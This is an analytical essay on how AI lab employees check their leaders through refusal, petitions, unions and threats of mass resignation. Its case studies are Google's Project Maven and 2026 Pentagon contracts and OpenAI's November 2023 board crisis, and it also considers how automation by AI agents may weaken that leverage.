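# Staff refusal and collective pressure as checks on the leaders of AI labs, and how automation changes them

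## What staff leverage is and why the size of a lab matters

Staff leverage is employees' ability to change a leader's decision by making it harder to carry out. It matters for AI governance because a few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and their employees have sometimes opposed their leaders. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists several such cases. Employees pushed back against military contracts, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and threatened to leave together until their dismissed chief executive returned. The labs are now building AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code and running experiments with little human direction. These agents can do some of the work that employees might refuse to do.

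Suppose the chief executive of a lab orders the release of a new model, and most of the people who built and tested it think it is unsafe. They do not control the board and cannot overrule the order, but they can refuse to prepare the release, sign a letter, resign, stop work together or talk to a newspaper. Whether any of this changes the chief executive's mind depends mainly on how much of the company's work would stop without them and how long the company would need to restart it.

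If a lab employs 5,000 people, its chief executive can probably find some who will do work that others refuse, though an objection from thousands is hard to hide. If it employs 50, there may be no colleague who can take over a refused task. But a lab with only 50 people presumably relies on AI agents for the rest of the work, so its leader may need those 50 less than their scarcity suggests. A smaller staff could therefore have more leverage or less, depending on what the agents can do without them.

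### What each form of action withholds

The most widely used terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of an organisation who think it is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to repair it through complaints or proposals, which he called voice. A person who leaves a lab withholds all their future work from it and may also take their knowledge to a competitor. Staff who only use voice keep working, and the leader can listen to their reasons and go ahead anyway.

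A believable threat to leave makes an employee's complaint harder to ignore, but the people who actually leave are often those who cared most, and their departure leaves fewer people to object. According to Brookings, some lab employees resigned when they found that they could not affect their company's direction, and others, often with similar ideas, took their places. That is some comfort to anyone who wants critics inside the labs, but it also means that the leader still got the work done.

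Refusal means declining a particular piece of work while remaining employed. The leader loses one person's labour on that task only. The employee gives up less than by resigning, but refusal works badly wherever somebody else, or an AI agent, can take over the task. A strike is a refusal by a group of employees to do any of their work for a time. It differs from mass resignation because the strikers intend to return and are still offering their labour on certain terms.

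A petition is a signed form of voice. The signatories go on working, but the leader can no longer claim that the staff agree, and the number of names gives some idea of how many might take stronger action. A leak, the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, takes away the leader's control over who knows what. It also needs the fewest people. A single engineer with the right document can bring in reporters, legislators or a court, even though one engineer's resignation rarely delays a company of thousands. A complaint to a regulator works the same way, but through an official channel.

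In the case of the disputed release, testers who refuse to take part withhold their results, strikers withhold the work needed for the launch, and people who sign a petition withhold the appearance of consent. Employees often combine these tactics. For example, a joint letter threatening resignation is a petition that gets its force from the threat to leave.

### Structural and associational power

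These actions work well for some groups of employees and not at all for others. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations, including unions, political parties, works councils (elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm) and worker representation on boards of directors. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system alone. Wright's two examples were a tight labour market and the strategic location of a group of workers within a key industry. The sociologist Beverly Silver, who adopted his terms, called the first marketplace bargaining power and the second workplace bargaining power.

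Marketplace power is easy to find at the labs. The investor writing for Brookings reported pay packages of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers and attributed them to supply and demand. Most technology companies can choose among thousands of people for most roles, the investor explained, but very few people can extend what a frontier model does. The clearest example of associational power is the letter of November 2023 in which most of OpenAI's employees, who had no union, threatened to leave. Their threat carried weight because they were also hard to replace, so it drew on both kinds of power.

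Workplace power is less familiar, but it bears more directly on automation. The website of the British socialist group Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century summarises Silver's main example, the strikes at General Motors in 1936 and 1937. In textile mills, workers within each stage of production had tended many similar machines side by side, so stopping some left the others running. On a car assembly line, each task depended on the one before, so a fairly small group of workers could halt thousands of others. The car workers' strength came from this position on the line. They had little marketplace power, because the assembly line had reduced the skill their jobs required and unemployment was high, and their unions were weak.

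A lab's sales and customer support resemble the mill, in that many people do similar work in parallel. Building a model is more like the assembly line. Teams prepare data, run the main training, train the model further to behave as intended, test it and put it into service, and each stage depends on the one before it. A few people at a necessary stage might hold up a release that hundreds of colleagues are ready to make. If agents made research skill plentiful, researchers would lose marketplace power, but those who still controlled a necessary stage could keep their workplace power, as the car workers did. They would lose that too once agents could run the stage without them.

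Wright's article also offers a reason to expect leaders to resist gains in staff power. He argued that employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganised, and do worse as workers gain the power to block decisions. Past some threshold, employers begin to do better again, because organised workers can help solve coordination problems and accept new technology more readily when their jobs are secure. On a graph, this relation looks like a backwards J. A lab whose staff can sometimes obstruct decisions but have no standing organisation for bargaining would be on the falling part of the curve, where each gain in staff power is a loss to the leader. The theory fits labs only roughly. Wright was writing about classes in capitalist economies, did not attempt a systematic empirical test, and assumed for simplicity that no workers own stock. He conceded that this assumption was unrealistic,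 and it is even less realistic at the labs, where employees commonly hold shares.

### Why staff count as a check

Boards, investors and regulators have formal powers that employees lack, but they see less of the work and see it later. Both points can be seen in detail at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because in October 2026 it filed the document that a US company must submit before selling shares to the public.

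Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how control of the company is divided among several classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, so the investors who buy them cannot outvote the founders on those matters. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. On that reading, the employees' votes count most when they side with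 the founders and are of little use for stopping them. Staff who oppose a founder's decision must therefore rely mostly on withholding their cooperation.

The same filing shows the delay. Anthropic submitted it on 26 October, but its revenue figures covered the six months to the end of June, so investors were reading figures about four months old for a company that had been growing very fast. Directors and trustees learn more, and sooner, but they depend heavily on what managers bring to them. Regulators need evidence and a law to act under. The staff running a training job or a safety test see the results as they arrive.

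The Brookings commentary bases its argument on this closeness to the work. Employees may notice flaws before their leaders do, they know which fixes would help and which would backfire, and they can act faster than a government can legislate. The commentary calls them society's first and last line of defence. Its author, an investor in the industry who spoke with employees at several labs, reports that executives agree with him in private, but readers cannot check this. He also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the training budgets, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars or more for one model.

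Another of his reasons, that he thought employees had less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of the company's stock, is now weaker. Anthropic has since attributed a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 to headcount growth, compared with a $510 million rise in cash pay. Employees paid in stock may see a danger early and still have a lot to lose by objecting.

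### How many people work at the labs

The labs have grown quickly so far. The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet that tracked a hiring boom at AI companies that year. The later count for Anthropic comes from its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). For OpenAI, Tetley (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the company's plans.

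| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | no figure | about 940 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | no figure |
| 30 September 2026 | no figure | about 5,300 |
| End of 2026 (planned) | about 8,000 | no figure |

Anthropic's staff grew about sixty-fold in under four years, and OpenAI's twelve-fold in about three. OpenAI was still expanding in July 2026, when it planned to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). It is uncertain whether OpenAI will reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, since that number was a plan and came from anonymous sources.

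These totals include all employees, most of whom do not train frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* reported that the planned hires would go mainly into product development, engineering, research and sales, and would include specialists who help business customers fit OpenAI's tools into their operations. A refusal by the sales staff would hurt revenue but would not affect the next training run.

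The group that could stop the training run is much smaller, and companywide headcounts do not list it separately. The nearest thing to an estimate is hearsay from nearly two years ago. The investor writing for Brookings said an accomplished technologist, whom he did not name, had told him that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He added that the number had since grown. If the true figure for a single lab is between a few dozen and a few hundred, the number of staff whose refusal would affect decisions about training may already be closer to 50 than to 5,000.

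### The smaller lab is a projection

Neither company's headcount is shrinking, and OpenAI reportedly plans to grow. The lab of 50 people is a projection based on what labs hope to automate. The number 50 is illustrative and doesn't come from any lab's staffing plan.

The inference has some support. AI agents already do part of the research at the leading labs. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. By his account, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that succeeded would need fewer people to improve its models, though it might keep hiring for everything else. Mowshowitz's reading is about how Anthropic plans to make progress and includes no forecast of how many people it will employ.

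Revenue gives a second, weak hint. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 and more than $6.6 million in the year after, nearly five times as much. Automation may have contributed, but so would higher demand for the product, which can multiply sales without changing what any employee does.

A lab's leader could come to depend on fewer staff in two ways. The whole company could shrink, which would show in its next filing. Or AI agents could take over the research while new hires go into sales and support, so that the leader needs the consent of fewer people. This second change requires no layoffs, and it could be well advanced while the lab reports record headcount.

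## Refusing a particular project: Google from 2018 to 2026

The best-documented refusals at an AI developer took place at Google, which had roughly 80,000 full-time employees in 2018 and so depended little on any one of them. After staff objected to military uses of AI that year, Google gave up a contract and published a pledge not to build weapons. Hundreds of employees asked it to refuse another military deal in 2026, but it signed.

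### Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. Google agreed to supply software for it in about September 2017. Most staff outside the cloud division heard of the contract only five months later, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran the division, told them the contract was worth $9 million. According to later reports, Google expected $15 million, rising to as much as $250 million. In June 2018, Greene wrote to staff that she had not always had accurate information.

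Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the others on a network. The feature was not part of Maven, but Google needed it to compete for contracts involving secret data, which Amazon and Microsoft already had permission to handle. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and postponed the feature. Another said that the engineers had reduced its scope. Admiring colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine.

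The nine had little structural power, in Wright's terms, because they were easy to replace. Bloomberg described the feature as not very difficult technically and said Google could easily find other engineers to build it. Hölzle presumably backed down because overruling them would have caused more trouble than the feature was worth just then. News of the boycott spread through the company, and the current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg called it a catalyst for the larger protests. An AI agent could have taken over the task, but that would not have stopped thousands of colleagues from hearing why nine people had refused it.

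Those colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven. More than 4,000 people signed, about 5% of full-time staff by Bloomberg's estimate. Reports from 2018 agree that thousands signed, though a 2026 *Washington Post* article, republished by News India Times as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, mentions only "hundreds" of signatures. About a dozen people resigned, according to other reports cited by Kan (2018) in *Google to End Involvement in Pentagon AI Project*. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* later put the number at 12 or more.

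On 1 June 2018, Greene told employees that Google would not seek another Maven contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, described the decision as an attempt to head off a staff rebellion.

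Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling the work as the petition had asked. The news item *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018) described an 18-month deal that would finish at the end of 2019, but 18 months from September 2017 is March 2019, the date The Next Web also gives. The Pentagon therefore kept Google's services for about nine months after the staff won.

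Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. The principles did not rule out selling to the military, and Google kept pursuing other defence contracts.

### What the refusal achieved

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the Maven work from Google, so the Pentagon still got its software. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with funding for several years. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models in classified settings. It is unclear how much time the military lost when it changed suppliers.

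Besides giving up one small contract, Google withdrew in October 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. According to Fortune (2018), the company said it disliked the plan to give all the work to a single supplier and could not be sure that the contract would fit its AI Principles. Bloomberg had already warned that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap. The protests may therefore have deprived Google of a chance at the contract, though it might have lost to Amazon or Microsoft anyway.

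Google's weapons pledge stood for six years and eight months, but it left room for a good deal of military business. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google later gave Israel's military more access to its AI tools. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI.

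Whether the Maven refusal succeeded depends on what the staff wanted. Those who did not want to help build a targeting system got their wish for several years, but anyone who hoped the Pentagon would go without one was disappointed, because Google's staff had no influence over Palantir. Employees who stopped their own lab from training a dangerous model would face the same limit if a competitor was ready to train it.

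### The same demand in 2026

By 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use general-purpose AI models for anything the law allows. Anthropic's Claude models were already helping the military to sort data and identify possible targets, but the company insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the first exception to employees in a memo that leaked. He wrote, as quoted by Lovely, that US agencies can legally buy personal data, including location records, and that AI could combine this data into profiles of citizens and their loyalties. He also wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk.

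The two sides did not agree, and in February the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its work and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Lovely writes that the government had previously used this designation only on companies tied to US adversaries. The military and its contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use its technology in wartime. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and employees of Google and OpenAI supported the challenge in a personal capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

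Anthropic's refusal came from its chief executive, and employees elsewhere tried to make their own leaders refuse too. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked both companies to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. They believed that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's worry that its rival would accept the terms first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage quoted on Manton Reece's blog (2026). Public signatures from both workforces might reassure leaders who would hold out only as long as their rival did.

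The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's.

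The signatures could show what staff thought but did not commit either company to anything. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Some of its employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The protests came too late to prevent the contract but may have changed some of its terms.

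Google's staff tried again in late April, while the company was still negotiating. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signatories reasoned that Google would be unable to see or limit what the military did with its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. They therefore thought any contractual limit would be unenforceable. Nine engineers had declined to build this kind of separation, called an air gap, in 2018.

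Google signed within days. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the agreement allows the models to be used for "any lawful purpose". The agreement also states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told her this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract, based on what had been made public, gave a stronger guarantee against some kinds of surveillance.

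### Why Google did not back down again

The 2026 protests involved staff at rival companies and more senior employees than the Maven protest had, but they were smaller inside Google. The April letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. That would have been little more than 1% of the workforce even in 2018. Google's employees could still gather thousands of signatures for another cause. In July 2026, more than 4,500 of them demanded protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

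That petition fits an explanation based on the job market, though the explanation works better for Google's ordinary engineers than for its AI researchers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. People who fear for their jobs have reason to avoid a quarrel with management over the Pentagon. But employees interviewed for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said that DeepMind had had no layoffs in years and worried about losing people. Google still went ahead, even though the letter's signatories included researchers whose departure would have hurt the company.

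Management had also learned from Maven. The same former employee said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In 2024 it fired 50 people who had protested against its Israeli contract. It had dropped the weapons pledge 14 months before the classified deal, so the signatories could no longer accuse it of breaking that pledge. Nolan's DeepMind source said many colleagues did not know about the deal, or even the letter, because the company had never clearly announced the negotiations. But secrecy alone cannot explain the different result, because Google had kept quiet about Maven too.

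The biggest change was in how much Google stood to lose by giving in to its employees. Maven brought Google a few million dollars at first, and the Pentagon did not punish the company for leaving. The Next Web values the classified AI market at tens of billions of dollars, and by April 2026 Google's leaders had seen the government blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left Google exposed and given the work to its competitors. A DeepMind researcher who supported the union told a reporter that staff leverage had always meant making a controversial project too damaging to the company to continue. By that reasoning, a protest as strong as the one that succeeded in 2018 could fail in 2026.

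Government pressure can explain only part of Google's refusal to yield to staff. Google had returned to large defence contracts by 2022 and withdrawn its pledge in 2025, well before the Pentagon turned on Anthropic. Its leaders already wanted this business, and the threat of punishment gave them another reason not to yield. Two main episodes are too few to show how much each cause contributed, but the job market looks like the weakest explanation for a decision about DeepMind's own models.

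The work had also become harder to refuse. Engineers could decline to join Maven because it was a separate project. But Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, serves students, businesses and soldiers, so nearly everyone who improves it helps the military a little. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids. The day after Google announced the classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned in October. Staff can still refuse some specific tasks. If the Pentagon asked Google to loosen a safety filter, for example, the person assigned to do it could refuse.

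### The union and the proposed research strikes

In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to turn protest into a standing organisation. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with their union. Only existing CWU members took part, although many headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. The union published neither the turnout nor its number of members at the lab, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 1,000 London staff supported the plan. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

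The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would protect people like the Group of Nine, who relied on an executive's patience. It would do less for a Gemini researcher unless it also covered work on general improvements that the military might later use.

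The organisers said they might hold "research strikes" if Google refused. According to Lovely, citing *The Guardian*, employees would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, but continue with minor updates so that managers would not notice. They would therefore withhold only the work for which skilled people are hardest to replace. The strikers would still be paid, and managers would find it hard to discipline them because nobody can prove that a researcher has held back an idea.

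The same concealment makes a research strike a poor bargaining tool. Research often disappoints for ordinary reasons, so a leader who cannot tell whether researchers are striking does not know what a concession would achieve. The organisers partly solved this by announcing the idea in advance. They would still need enough participants to prevent colleagues, including DeepMind staff in other countries, from making the same improvements. AI agents able to find those improvements would weaken the strike further. Liguori told Steinhorn that the labs cannot withstand strikes because models like Gemini need constant maintenance, but said she was not claiming that a strike was close.

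On 19 May DeepMind's leaders declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service (Communication Workers Union (CWU), *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). This gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, extendable by agreement (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks failed. A CWU official complained that management had sent personnel staff who treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

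Early in November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The result would legally bind Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a *WIRED* report. At the start of December the organisers were still preparing for the vote, and hoped that more than half of the 1,200 people they now expected the union to represent would take part.

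Winning the ballot might not give the unions a say over military contracts. DeepMind's management argues that the law would require it to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google had taken a similar line in May, when it declined the request and described it as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". If that position holds, the unions could win recognition and still need Google's consent, or the threat of a strike, to get the right to refuse projects. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

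## Threatening to leave together: OpenAI in November 2023

Google's employees asked their leaders to turn down particular contracts, whereas OpenAI's staff defended their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board of directors dismissed him in November 2023. Almost the whole staff threatened to quit, and within two days they had most of what they wanted.

Much of what the public knows about those days comes from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of the dismissal was right. Several witnesses had something at stake. Microsoft was a defendant, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, held shares in the company worth about $7 billion.

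### From dismissal to return

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors were supposed to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' returns. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The four were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned that day. In their public statement, quoted by OODA Loop, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples.

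Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had collected evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He compiled a 52-page memo for the outside directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Asked how he had thought employees would react to the dismissal, he said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

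On Saturday OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but that night the board told staff he would not return. It replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI subsidiary.

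The staff letter appeared on Monday morning, and Neowin printed it in full in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first. The total was above 650 at 11:45 a.m., above 700 shortly after 2 p.m. and above 737 by 7 p.m., according to McKay's updates in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

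Sutskever was one of them. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had feared the company would be destroyed. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site, reported that he told the jury that reversing himself was "a Hail Mary".

The other three directors held out through Monday. On Wednesday 22 November, five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, but D'Angelo kept his, so the staff did not get the complete change of board they had demanded. Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested as a director, became chair. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

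The staff were only partly responsible for Altman's return. The directors were already negotiating over it before anyone signed the letter, and investors were also pressing for it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. But the investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and much of their case rested on the danger that the company they had invested in would soon have no employees.

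### What made the threat believable

People who threaten to resign together need somewhere to go, and each has to believe that the others will go too. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the legal work for the new subsidiary was done within 24 hours and that Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion on hiring Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had built supercomputers for OpenAI, so employees who moved could have continued much of their work with similar models and machines.

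Nadella told the court that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, in testimony reported by Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Helping the staff win was not his main aim, and he denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. But Microsoft's offer affected the board. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider.

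Her earlier remark about destroying the company suggests why. A director who could accept the end of OpenAI might not give in just because its employees were leaving. Their work would at least slow down if they scattered across the industry, but if they all went to Microsoft, the same people would build the same systems for a company without a nonprofit board, and the directors would have given up OpenAI for nothing.

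Without Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, the researchers could still have found jobs easily, and many might have gone to Google or a new company led by Altman. But they would have had to negotiate separately, and a new company would have needed months to get enough computing power. Some researchers would probably have waited to see what their colleagues did. The threat to leave would still have worried investors, but it would have put much less pressure on directors who were prepared to see OpenAI close.

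The near-unanimous support mattered because it left the board with 23 people who had not signed. If only half the staff had signed, the directors could have hoped to keep about 385 people, more than Anthropic employed at the time, and could have said that the staff were divided. The company's ability to keep training models would then have depended on who stayed. Three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned on the first day, but their resignations alone had not brought Altman back.

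Speed helped the staff because they had a plan ready and the board did not. PYMNTS reported that Shear had promised to investigate the dismissal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust". Given a month, he might have shown employees the evidence in Sutskever's memo, and some might have changed their minds. The directors could have looked for new managers and made offers to the people they most needed to keep. Competitors could have used the delay to recruit OpenAI's staff, but on balance it would probably have helped the board, which had not yet made its case for the dismissal.

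The directors also had nobody to replace the employees threatening to leave. Two technology executives reportedly declined to become chief executive before Shear accepted. The proposed merger with Anthropic would have come closest to providing a replacement workforce, because Anthropic's staff already knew how to build frontier models. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If the talks had succeeded, the board could have responded to the letter by accepting the resignations.

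If the board had had AI agents good enough to keep ChatGPT running and continue the research, it could have let many employees leave, but it would still have needed Microsoft to supply the computers the agents ran on. Nadella wanted Altman's team and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so he had little reason to help the board manage without them. Automation strengthens whoever controls the computing power, which in November 2023 was Microsoft.

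Of the four conditions, Microsoft's offer seems to have mattered most. It made leaving easier for employees and holding out less useful for the directors, and it probably encouraged some people to sign who would otherwise have hesitated. But the staff never had to carry out the threat. They had written only that they "may" resign, and nobody knows how many of the 747 would have joined Microsoft.

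### Why people signed

Loyalty to Altman best explains the earliest departures. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned on Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a Microsoft job offer. On Monday, the research scientist Noam Brown wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

But some of the people who signed did not trust Altman. Murati testified that he had not always been honest with her and had set executives against each other. She also said he had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She and Sutskever both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, although they had produced much of the case for dismissing him.

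Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for very advanced AI, gave a different reason for signing. According to a news report carried by the website SarkariForms, she told the jury she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer therefore led even people who did not want to accept it to sign.

Most of the letter is about the board's conduct. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had replaced the interim chief executive after two days. This grievance was justified. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation either. Toner acknowledged in court that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever called the process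 "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. He also admitted relying on what Murati told him without checking it with others. Most employees could not have known that a 52-page memo existed, so from their perspective the board had dismissed a successful chief executive for no stated reason.

Still, distrust of an unexplained decision is a reason to demand an explanation. The staff demanded that the board reverse the decision first.

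Peer pressure is harder to establish. Support for the letter was very visible. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that several employees, including Murati, posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". In 2024 Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley's account was secondhand, and both women had lost their board seats in the dispute.

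The number of signatures rose from 500 to more than 737 within a day. This could have happened because people signed once enough of their colleagues had, or because they agreed with the letter but were slow to see it. By the afternoon, though, anyone who had not signed belonged to a small minority in a company that Altman might soon be running again.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, led by Thrive Capital, that would let employees sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Information reported at the time that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that the sale would go ahead after his return. An employee who had counted on selling shares worth several million dollars stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed.

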